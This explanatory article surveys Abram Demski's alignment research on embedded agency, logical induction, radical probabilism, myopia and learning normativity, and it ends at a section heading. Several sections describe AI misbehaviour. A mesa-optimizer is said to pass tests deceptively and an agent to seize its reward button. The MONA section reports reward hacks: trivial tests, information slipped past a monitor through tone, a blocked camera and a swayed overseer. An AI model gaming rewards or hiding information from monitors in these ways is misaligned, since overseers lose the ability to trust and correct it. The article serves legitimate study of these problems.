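# Abram Demski's research on embedded agency and learning normativity

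## Describing an agent that is part of the world it acts on

Abram Demski is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. He worked for many years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. His profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, now lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE. He specialises in agent foundations, the attempt to say precisely, and where possible mathematically, what an agent is. Throughout his work, he asks how a system with limited time and memory can reason well, learn what people want and deserve their trust when it is itself part of the world it reasons about.

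### The standard picture

Demski starts from a picture of rational choice that statistics, economics and AI research share. An agent begins with a prior, which is a probability for each way the world might be. Observations come in, and the agent revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, lowering those of worlds that made the observations unlikely. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. The agent then takes the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities of the worlds $w$:

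$$\arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid \text{observations})\, U(w, a)$$

A driver wants to get home quickly and thinks the probability of a jam on the motorway is 0.2. The motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 in a jam, so it takes 28 minutes on average, which is faster than a back road that always takes 35. If a traffic report raises the probability of a jam to 0.5, the motorway's average rises to 40 minutes, and the driver should switch to the back road.

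The formula assumes that the utility function is given, but specifying one is much of the difficulty with AI systems. Developers can rarely write down what they want, so they optimize something measurable that tends to correlate with it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure used in place of a goal stops tracking the goal once someone optimizes it hard. For example, a hospital told to shorten its waiting list can do so by refusing to add patients. Alignment researchers divide the problem into outer alignment, choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, getting a system that pursues that objective. Solving outer alignment does not solve inner alignment, because training selects a system for its scores, regardless of why it scores well.

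### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Embedded Agency*, ask how this picture changes when the agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on, and smaller than that world. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, led MIRI's agent foundations team at the time. They published the work in autumn 2018 as both a hand-drawn comic and a longer text, followed by a lightly rewritten paper early the next year. A large revision in August 2020 added much new material by Demski. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists new discussions of random exploration, logical uncertainty, Goodhart's law and the prediction of rare catastrophes, among other topics. The paper version, *Embedded Agency* (2019), describes the text as an informal survey of obstacles. It proves no new theorems, and those it uses come from earlier logicians and from colleagues.

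Alexei, the first of the two characters in "Embedded Agency", is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei's task is to find the inputs that give the best output. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what follows from a given game's rules. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

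The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI's prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate. A program of $\ell$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. AIXI chooses whatever maximizes expected total reward under that prior. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all computable environments. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

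Emmy is a robot in the real world, with no screen and controller separating her from her surroundings. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She can reason about herself and change herself, perhaps for the worse. She is made of parts, which consist of the same stuff as everything else and may come to work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy embedded, and they use these four complications to divide the subject into four problems. They warn that the problems are entangled. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which events count as the agent's outputs.

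### Decision theory: the five-and-ten problem

To pick the best action, an agent needs some account of what would happen if it took each of the others. The game gives Alexei this account. Emmy's choice, however, is part of the world she is reasoning about, and she will make only one. If she knows herself well enough to predict that choice, it is unclear what she can say about the actions she won't take.

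The simplest case in which this causes trouble is the five-and-ten problem, which MIRI's Benya Fallenstein wrote up in 2013. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose it already knows it will take the $5. It would ordinarily evaluate the $10 by computing the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $10. But that requires dividing by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

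An agent that works by logical proof gets the wrong answer. Let A be the agent's program and U the program for the world, each with access to the other's code. U returns the amount A takes: 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. A spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the search runs long enough, A always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to find no such proof.

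The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A formal system might be expected to vouch for its own proofs, in the sense of proving, for any statement P, that if P has a proof then P is true. Löb showed that the system can do this only for statements it can prove anyway. In symbols, with □ for "is provable":

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Let P be the statement "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

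1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. A's search finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10. In ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it, so "if A returns 10 then U returns 0" is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. This reasoning is simple enough for the formal system to carry out itself.
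6. By Löb's theorem the system can therefore prove P with no supposition at all. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every statement in the proof is true, including P, because this agent never takes the $10. The mistake is using "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a reason to refuse the $10, when that sentence is true only because the agent refuses. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they call related cases in settings without formal proofs spurious counterfactuals. Searching longer does not help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

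The example is slightly rigged, as they admit, because the code treats 5 and 10 differently. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both actions yield, then take the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs are also short, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If U is replaced with a complicated program that behaves identically, the agent again finds the spurious proof first.

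An agent that is uncertain of its own behaviour, as any real machine presumably is, avoids the division by zero, but its expectations can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects right turns to go badly because the damage would also make it insane, so it turns left whatever lies to the right. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at random moments it cannot foresee, would base its expectations on experience. This fixes many cases but fails where acting unpredictably and acting reliably have different consequences. For example, a candidate for a job as a security guard may find that a rare, random theft goes unpunished, but a shrewd interviewer can detect a settled disposition to steal and reject the candidate.

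Demski and Garrabrant do not expect future AI systems to pass up the larger sum in this way. People choose the $10 without effort, but nobody can write down what they are doing when they imagine the alternative. Whoever poses the problem has already divided the world into an agent and surroundings with a gap where the agent fits, which makes the problem look easy from outside. An embedded agent would have to make that division from within, and its surroundings may contain several things that nearly fit the gap, such as a copy running the same code or someone able to predict it. Updateless decision theory, which follows the policy that looked best before any observation, handles many of these cases but needs a prior that covers every situation. A full solution would tell an agent what follows from actions it will not take, including logically impossible ones, and how far its choice also determines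 what its near-copies do. Garrabrant later worked on part of this problem with a mathematical framework called finite factored sets. *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, presents the framework as a way to model such dependencies without taking "belief" or "agency" as basic notions.

### Embedded world-models

Bayesian reasoning works best when the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Even without realizability, if predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened, the agent's total score never falls more than $\log(1/\pi)$ below that of a hypothesis with prior weight $\pi$. For example, a hypothesis with prior weight 1/1024 can beat the agent by at most ten bits over all time.

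Other guarantees also fail without realizability. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads one time in three and two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the agent will keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other as long as the coin is tossed. Estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes can all go wrong in the same way. The existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well, as opposed to predicting well, also assume realizability, which is false for Emmy from the start.

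An embedded agent also has to include itself in its model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong, so no fixed map can be accurate. The same paradox arises in rock-paper-scissors between players who can predict each other, and game theorists resolve it by having the players randomize. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, which extend this solution. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device, and they randomize wherever a definite answer would make itself false. They let agents reason about one another as ordinary parts of the world, but only with unlimited computing power. They therefore leave out logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about consequences of one's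 beliefs that one has not had time to work out.

A small agent must also think in terms of tables and chairs rather than particles, and move between levels of description that do not quite agree. Its goals may even refer to something that a better theory of the world no longer contains. Demski and Garrabrant want an account of rational belief from inside the world, with foundations as firm as those Bayesian theory gives to Alexei. They do not require it to run on a real computer, but they object that AIXI explains good reasoning by making the reasoner far larger than the world it reasons about.

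### Robust delegation and the four forms of Goodhart's law

An agent too small for its task can learn, improve itself or build a more capable successor. For an agent inside the world, these are much the same, because its future self is just another part of the environment. The initial agent decides what the successor will be like, but has to trust something whose actions it cannot predict. The successor, in turn, has to serve a less capable agent, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler's ideas about the world may make no sense, and a clever helper could choose questions that make it appear to want nearly anything. A solution would let an agent hand its goals to a smarter successor with good reason to expect the successor to serve them.

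Goodhart's law stands in the way, and here the survey relies on a classification by David Manheim and Garrabrant into four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because a proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score partly selects for high noise. A basketball team chosen for height alone will play worse than the link between height and skill suggests. Bayesian estimates can correct for this. Suppose true quality $y$ averages 0 with a variance of 1, and the measured score is either $y$ + 10 or $y$ − 10 with equal probability. A score of 10.5 then almost certainly means a quality of 0.5, and a score of −8 almost certainly means a quality of 2, so the option with the lower score is better. The correction is only as good as the prior it uses, so the realizability problem applies here too.

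In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when strong optimization leads to unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds, perhaps with no warning at milder levels. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, limits this danger but optimizes less. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. As optimization gets stronger, the four types appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial, so success against the earlier ones is poor evidence about the later ones.

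The successor might be able to use its own intelligence to work out what people want. If programmers give AIXI a reward button, its best strategy is to seize the button. An agent that instead judges each plan by its *current* estimate of what people value has no reason to tamper with the estimate, because tampering looks bad by that estimate. But if the agent locates value in human preferences, it may still find it easiest to change those preferences, for example with a drug that makes people want only the drug. The open problem is how to direct an agent toward what people value without giving it a reason to manipulate whatever indicates those values.

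### Subsystem alignment

Emmy's parts can also cause trouble. Someone who cannot solve a problem directly may search a large space of programs for one that solves it, which is how machine learning produces a translation system that nobody could write by hand. If the space is rich enough, the program selected may itself be an optimizer with its own objective. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer, a term they take from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues whose draft title was "The Inner Alignment Problem". The program's objective must have helped during the search, or the program would not have been selected, but it can diverge from the original objective afterwards. For example, evolution selected for reproduction, but the intelligent animals it produced want many other things.

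A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might do well on tests just to survive them, then change course later. In a simplified case added in the 2020 revision, a good program prints 1 forever, a single 0 is a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. Among programs of length $L$ that eventually print a 0, the longest wait for the first 0 is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Being certain about an arbitrary program of that length would require watching it for at least that long. Averaging over programs does not help, because there are only exponentially many of them, and dividing by an exponential leaves a function that still outgrows every computable one. The argument applies only to testing arbitrary programs, so it gives little reason to doubt methods that look inside a system, and it arguably supports them. A solution would be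 a way to solve hard problems by search without producing optimizers that work against the searcher.

### Reception

The moderators of LessWrong, the discussion site where the work appeared, put the first post, *Embedded Agents*, on their list of recommended posts. It later ranked first of 75 in the site's vote on the year's best writing, though *2018 Review* records that only 59 of 430 eligible members took part. In *Announcement AI Alignment Prize Round 4 Winners*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the series one of two first prizes of $7,500, chosen from ten entries. These honours came from a small circle already interested in the subject. Some of the warmest praise was for the explanation, and one reader said it was the first time they felt they understood MIRI's research.

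Another reader asked what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency covers, and what the other large parts are. Garrabrant gave no figure and said he was still trying to find out what the other parts are. He replied that the series mostly repackages MIRI's earlier list of problems around one central mystery, and that agent foundations relates to other alignment research roughly as science relates to engineering. Other researchers start from a plan for safe AI and fix the flaws they find, while his group tries to build understanding until the problem looks easier. He acknowledged that such work is more likely to help if advanced AI is a long way off, but said it should also remain useful if the field changes a lot.

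The embedded agency programme is hard to judge from outside. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a survey for donors by the pseudonymous writer Larks, found MIRI's work technical, abstract, rarely of local use, and dependent on "considerable belief in their long-term vision". *Embedded Curiosities*, MIRI's afterword to the series, describes a worry that the basic concepts of agency are wrong, as their failure in the embedded case suggests, and that developers who build powerful systems with confused concepts will be in a bad position. It disclaims any direct link between each puzzle and a particular AI failure. The afterword explains why the work might matter, but it gives donors no way to tell whether the work is succeeding.

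The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more philosophical doubt. In *Realism about rationality*, Ngo (2018) questioned a mindset he saw as common in the rationalist community around LessWrong. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum, which physics captures exactly, or like evolutionary fitness, a useful idea that nobody can write down as a formula for a given animal. Demski took this as a claim about MIRI and those close to it. He answered that he leaned towards fitness himself, but that the
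 choice mattered little because biologists were still right to want a theory of evolution. Ngo then narrowed his objection, saying that perfect rationality may not be a coherent idea and that MIRI seemed to study intelligence mainly in that limit. Demski replied that agent foundations had inherited the ideal from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic.

A third participant in the exchange raised a version of the doubt that is harder to answer. The critic argued that engineers can build one abstraction on another only if each is very precise. A loose theory supports conclusions about things close to it, but there are too many layers between MIRI's theory and machine learning practice, and then between that practice and advanced AI. Demski replied that confidence in a system's safety, as in computer security, can rest on an argument with a few very likely assumptions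 and does not require exact prediction. The critic answered that those assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build. Demski agreed that this was the real point of disagreement and left a fuller reply for later. His priorities have since moved somewhat in the critic's direction. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, he writes that he now gives perfecting decision theory a lower priority than modelling something closer to what happens in the leading AI companies.

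## Forming beliefs with limited computation, and predicting without steering

Demski and Garrabrant raise logical uncertainty as one problem for embedded agents. Someone may know which program a computer is running and what input it received, yet be unsure of the output because working it out would take hours. Thinking would reduce this uncertainty, but further observation would not. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty.

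*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a digit of pi to show why standard probability theory doesn't fit a reasoner with limited computation. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose B is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation gives B a probability of zero. So the theory describes a reasoner who has already finished every calculation. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. One repair is to apply the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B, but that gives no guidance on what to believe before then.

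### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues answer with an imaginary stock market. A slow process proves theorems one by one. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence on day $n$ is that day's price. The traders are programs that use the prices to decide what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its net worth never falls below some fixed floor, however the undecided sentences turn out. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, where "efficient" means that the trader's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

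Suppose shares in claims like "this digit of pi is a 7", for digits far out in pi, all trade at $0.05. About one such digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that buys one share in each claim pays $0.05 per share and gets back $0.10 on average. After a thousand digits, it is about $50 ahead. It can keep its stake small by waiting for old shares to pay out before buying new ones, so its profit can grow without limit while its risk stays bounded. Prices that stayed at $0.05 would break the criterion, as would prices that stayed at $0.15, which would let a seller profit in the same way. The price has to approach $0.10 unless some efficient program can predict the digits better, in which case prices have to follow that program's predictions.

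The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. Roughly, it runs more and more traders, gives each a limited budget and pools their trades. Each day it looks for prices at which the pooled trades could gain almost nothing, whatever the truth is. The resulting beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and they pick up patterns in mathematics long before proofs are available. The reasoner also learns what it currently believes, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

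The criterion relaxes an old standard of rationality. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee a loss. One argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks those laws is open to such bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this argument to Frank Ramsey. A logical inductor only has to withstand bets that an efficient program could find. This makes the standard achievable, but the algorithm is very wasteful, it does not choose what to think about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

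The paper draws on Demski's earlier work, though he is not one of its five authors. In 2012 he formally stated one requirement on a good reasoner, and the paper's authors know of no earlier formal statement of it. The reasoner should give a probability above zero to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. The paper also cites a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Demski, which ruled out a rival way of assigning probabilities to logical claims by showing that no program can even approximate it.

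Since then Demski has mostly explained the theory and drawn out its implications. He collects this work in a twelve-post sequence, "Consequences of Logical Induction" (also titled *Implications of Logical Induction*). Some of the posts try to make the theory intuitive. Others, which he describes as more speculative, use it to question basic principles of probability and decision theory.

### Changing one's mind without certainty

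Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020), the fullest of these explanations, mostly does without the market. It is based on Richard Jeffrey's philosophy, which reached many of the same conclusions decades earlier with no apparent interest in limited computation. Jeffrey rejected the view that every rational change of belief is a Bayesian update, in which the agent observes some proposition E, becomes certain of it, and sets its probability for each hypothesis H to the old value of $P(H \mid E)$.

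The philosopher David Lewis had defended that rule with a Dutch book spread over time. Suppose an agent gives E a probability of 0.5, and gives H a probability of 0.8 if E is true, but will move to only 0.6 on H when it learns E. A bookie sells the agent a bet for $0.80 that pays $1 if H is true, with a refund if E is false. They also bet $0.10 at even money, and the agent wins that bet if E is true. If E is false, the agent gets its refund and loses $0.10. If E is true, it wins $0.10 but sells the bet on H back for $0.60, losing $0.20. It ends up $0.10 down in both cases.

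Demski objects that the bookie has to know beforehand how the agent will update. An agent that moved up to 0.95 would profit from the same bets whenever E was true, and a bookie with inside knowledge can be expected to win money. The argument also works only if E becomes certain, so that both sides agree on whether the refund is due. It therefore shows only that an agent should update by Bayes' rule if it can foresee its own updates and its evidence is certain.

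If the evidence is uncertain but the agent can still foresee its updates, the argument supports only a weaker rule, which Demski calls rigidity. The agent may change its probability for E, but what it believes about H given E, and given not-E, has to stay the same. When the probability of E moves to $q$, this produces a Jeffrey update:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = q\,P(H \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(H \mid \neg E)$$

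For example, a householder is 40% sure that he just saw someone duck behind a corner. If the chance of a burglary is 0.5 given that someone was there and 0.05 otherwise, the new probability of a burglary is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23.

The order of Jeffrey updates matters, which Jeffrey himself saw as a defect. Take two claims A and B, each at 0.5, with a probability of 0.3 that both are true and 0.3 that both are false. Moving B to 0.6 and then A to 0.6 leaves A at 0.60 and B at about 0.615, because the second update disturbs the first. Doing them the other way round swaps the two figures. Jeffrey's remedy, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl also championed, is virtual evidence. The agent specifies only the strength and direction of the evidence, as a ratio, and multiplies its odds by that ratio:

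$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a mathematician starts at even odds on whether some large number is prime. A quick heuristic test favours primality by 9 to 1, which makes the odds 9 to 1 and the probability 0.90. Later, a better test gives 20 to 1 against, so the odds become 9 to 20 and the probability falls to 9/29, or about 0.31. The order of the tests doesn't affect the final result. The probability never reached 1, and no finite ratio could have lowered it from there. The method also lets people combine the judgements of experts whose raw data they cannot follow, provided those judgements are independent.

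Jeffrey gave up rigidity as well. An agent that cannot foresee its updates may then change its mind in almost any way. Demski admits that this sounds pointless to someone designing an AI system, but it makes sense under logical uncertainty, because the agent may know exactly which rule produces its updates and still be unable to predict them before running the computation.

Some constraints on rational belief still hold, and Demski derives them from betting too. Beliefs must eventually settle. If an agent's probability for a claim keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a bookie can repeatedly buy a share from it at $0.40 and sell it back at $0.60, gaining $0.20 each time. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that beliefs settle, since the Bayesian with two wrong theories of a fair coin swings like this forever. An agent's present belief must also equal the average of what it expects to believe later,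 since otherwise it should change its belief now. And if events to which it gives 80% happen 90% of the time, it should notice and adjust, although here the bookie risks a loss.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people should trust their future beliefs. Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who doesn't is open to a Dutch book over time. Rescorla (2016) recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some critics found this requirement so implausible that they concluded something must be wrong with such arguments in general. Demski answers that one should trust a process of reasoning, which doesn't mean trusting whatever one happens to believe next. For example, someone about to take a mind-altering pill has no reason to defer to the beliefs it will produce. However, he has no precise account of which changes continue one's thinking and which disrupt it.

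One reader objected that if radical probabilism generalizes Bayesian reasoning, it can't guarantee more than Bayesian reasoning does. The proofs that beliefs settle and become calibrated seemed to borrow from logical induction. Demski conceded the contradiction and weakened his claim, calling the view "mostly a generalization". Another reader worried that a bookie with far more computing power could work out how any non-Bayesian thinks and exploit it. Demski replied that logical induction allows only computationally efficient bookies. Both answers depend on logical induction's market. Jeffrey's philosophy shows that beliefs can change rationally without Bayes' rule, but so far only logical induction specifies where the changes come from. Demski says he still lacks the practical tools he had hoped for, such as a matching theory of information.

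### Accurate forecasts that change the world

A good predictor changes its beliefs when they disagree with the world. A high accuracy score doesn't guarantee this, because a system can also score well by making the world easier to predict. In Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", the makers of a forecasting system want only accuracy. According to a summary in the later post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the system's forecasts move share prices and votes, and it begins to nudge people to be more predictable.

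A bank run shows how training could reward this. Suppose that if a trusted system puts a bank's chance of failure at 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second leaves less uncertainty, so its average penalty under the usual logarithmic scoring is about 0.06, against 0.20 for the first. Training that selects for low penalties therefore favours the forecast that ruins the bank, even if the system doesn't search for such forecasts on purpose. If someone tends to do whatever the system predicts they will do, training strengthens the predictions that work best as suggestions, and the person's behaviour becomes even more regular.

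Demski's 2019 sequence *Partial Agency* is about systems that optimize through some causal routes and not others. The opening post, also called *Partial Agency*, argues that ordinary training on examples discourages a kind of manipulation in which a predictor gives a slightly worse answer now to make a later question easier. When the later question arrives, training strengthens whatever parts of the network answered it well, including parts that did nothing to set it up. Only the parts that did the setup are weakened for the worse earlier answer, so they tend to lose influence. Evan Hubinger had been calling this short-sighted pattern myopia. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, is different because it deliberately passes credit back to earlier steps.

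In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski traces the difference to feedback. A forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance and then sees rain knows which forecast to adjust and in which direction. Someone learning to act often doesn't know which past action caused a result or what the alternatives would have led to. Many systems therefore use prediction to learn how to act. One part estimates future reward, and another learns to prefer actions that raise the estimate. Other methods skip the estimate, credit every earlier action and let the errors average out, but their signal is noisier and, as far as Demski could tell, they need the same situations to keep recurring.

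On this view, the predictive part needs protection from the agent's goals, or its beliefs may drift towards whatever is convenient. Demski found that unsatisfying because one part of the agent would serve accuracy and another would serve reward. If the agent could modify itself, it might remove the division that let it learn. He calls this a concern about tiling, the property that a self-modifying agent would preserve its own design. He also suggested that learning with models always brings some myopia, but he labelled the post "slightly crazy" and did not give the claim a high probability.

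### Why myopia is hard to define

Demski tried for a general definition later in the sequence. Let decision $n$ aim to maximize a weighted sum of the rewards $r_i$ at all steps:

$$\sum_i f_n(i)\, r_i$$

An ordinary far-sighted agent uses the same weights for every decision. An absolutely myopic agent puts all the weight on the current reward, so $f_n(n) = 1$ and every other weight is zero. Demski calls an agent myopic if its weights depend on $n$. But this definition doesn't cover the bank run, where the forecast earns its reward on the same step, so an absolutely myopic predictor would still choose the ruinous forecast. He also considered defining myopia as refusing changes that would leave every step better off. That definition covers more cases, but it describes only what the agent fails to do.

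Myopia may not last, either. Suppose each step can give up 1 point to give the next step 3. A myopic agent never does this, even though nearly every step in a long chain would gain 2 points overall if they all did. If the steps could in effect coordinate, the myopia would disappear. Demski notes that systems able to change themselves often have reason to become more consistent over time.

Hubinger suggested a system whose goal concerns only its output, not the consequences. Demski answered that one can rewrite any goal about the world as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output on its expected consequences. Hubinger agreed, and specified a score computed without considering consequences at all. This states the aim well, but it doesn't provide a way to tell from a trained system's behaviour which kind of score it has learned. When another reader complained of having no idea what myopia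 meant, Demski replied that he thought all the existing definitions were too hasty, including his own.

Other critics doubted that training could produce partial agency. Wei Dai pointed out that a capable system might tamper with the stored answer or the computer's record of its error, and Demski agreed that myopia alone does not rule this out. Rohin Shah expected that a system able to reason would see what it was missing and move towards full agency if it was really pursuing some simple long-term goal. Demski accepted that a very intelligent system could change the rules it was trained under, and claimed only that training can favour partial agency while those rules hold.

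### Myopic training at Google DeepMind

Shah was later the senior author of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an experimental test of myopic training. *MONA* addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. It focuses on multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later payoff. The paper names Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents as an earlier idea with a similar aim.

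Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the current reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the later rewards. In their place an overseer judges how useful the action looks for the future, and the action is trained on the immediate reward plus that approval:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{\text{immediate}} + r^{\text{approval}}$$

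The system can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal model of the training set-up to prove that such a system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

They tested MONA in three small environments designed to encourage reward hacking. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a weak model by current standards, wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests and bad code that passed them. MONA earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests, even though both methods received the same feedback.

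In another environment, the model summarized loan applications with one forbidden piece of information removed, then decided each case from its summary alone. With ordinary training, it learned to convey the forbidden information through the summary's tone, which a monitor did not notice. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on that information. In the last environment, a simple grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. Agents trained with a long enough horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

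The protection depends on the source of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the model learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen copy, and the hack returned. Demski has raised a similar possibility in a discussion of language models. He thinks that if a frozen model has many exploitable inputs, a planner trained to work with it could plausibly find them without anyone steering it toward them.

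MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that stores the expected answers. The ruinous bank forecast is another single-step hack, since the announcement and its reward fall within one step. Like Demski's definition of myopia, MONA does not rule it out. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. They also expect MONA to reduce performance, because it would rarely find excellent strategies that no human understands. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended closer monitoring and reserved MONA for systems that far exceed human ability.

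## Learning what is correct when no feedback can be fully trusted

MONA depends on an overseer's judgement, and overseers make mistakes, as do the people who write rules, demonstrate tasks and rate answers. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski asks how a system could learn correct behaviour when any of this feedback might be wrong. He calls correct behaviour "normativity", meaning roughly what people convey with the word "should".

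### The example of language

English has right and wrong usage, and nearly everyone who grows up speaking it learns the difference, yet nothing a learner can consult defines correct English. Usage, native speakers' judgements and stated rules all carry a lot of information about it, but each can be wrong. Most of what people write is correct, though a child has to learn to disregard their typos. Native speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is right. They can also state some rules, but these hold only in typical cases, and linguists have struggled for years to complete them.

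Demski's aim differs from those of imitation learning and value learning. Imitation learning trains a system to do what people do, so a perfect imitator would reproduce their typos. In value learning, a system tries to work out what people value so that it can pursue those values. But Demski thinks norms come out of complicated negotiations between people and need not maximize any set of values. He also thinks a learner can surpass its teachers, because people recognize good English more reliably than they produce it. They can correct what they have just said, and they could tell if a system wrote more clearly and accurately than any human author.

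Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman (2021), in a review of *Learning Normativity* modelled on academic peer review, objected that language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and people who lay down rules of grammar often have social or political aims. A superhuman writer would therefore outdo people at many tasks with separate norms rather than approach one ideal. The objection weakens the example of language more than the research agenda, as the reviewers recognized, because a learner facing many local norms still has to cope with unreliable feedback. Another reader suggested that rules fail to capture language mainly because usage keeps changing. Demski replied that if English stopped changing today, people still could not state all its rules.

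### Nine requirements

Demski turns the example into nine requirements in three groups, the first of which he calls "no perfect feedback". A system should be able to learn even though any single piece of feedback may be corrupt. People should be able to give feedback without being certain of it, and virtual evidence is well suited to this. The system should also be able to revise its view of what the feedback meant. For example, a reader who calls a story "weird" may mean that it is bad or only that it is unusual. A system might also discover that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch.

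The alignment researcher John Wentworth had worked on the same problem and proposed a "communication prior", which treats feedback as a message that someone chose for its effect. His example was the word game Codenames, in which one clue has to point to several words. The clue "blue" could refer to the pair "sky" and "sapphire" or the pair "sky" and "water", but a player who meant the second pair would probably have said something like "weather", so the first is more likely. Demski agreed that his own model lacked anything like this, but objected that building in one theory of communication could leave the system stuck with that theory's faults. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism. He had suggested that the system could treat its own source code as another fallible message, but he had almost no theory to show that the system would move beyond its starting point.

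The second group, "no perfect loss function", comes from a regress in specifying the loss function, the score that training is meant to minimize. If developers write down human values directly, whatever they write will fail because of Goodhart's law. If they have the system learn the values, they must specify how it should learn, and a mistake there can lead it to manipulate people or seize control of its own reward. If they have it learn how to learn, they must specify that process too. Each step helps, but the developers still have to specify something correctly.

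Demski proposes that a system should not fully trust a loss function at any level of feedback, should be able to learn at every level, and should share what it learns between levels. For example, the first level might be a rating of an answer, the second evidence about tired raters, and the third a view on how to weigh that evidence. Sharing matters because people can't give feedback at infinitely many levels. A preference for simple explanations, for instance, is useful at all three of these levels.

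### Feedback on how a system thinks

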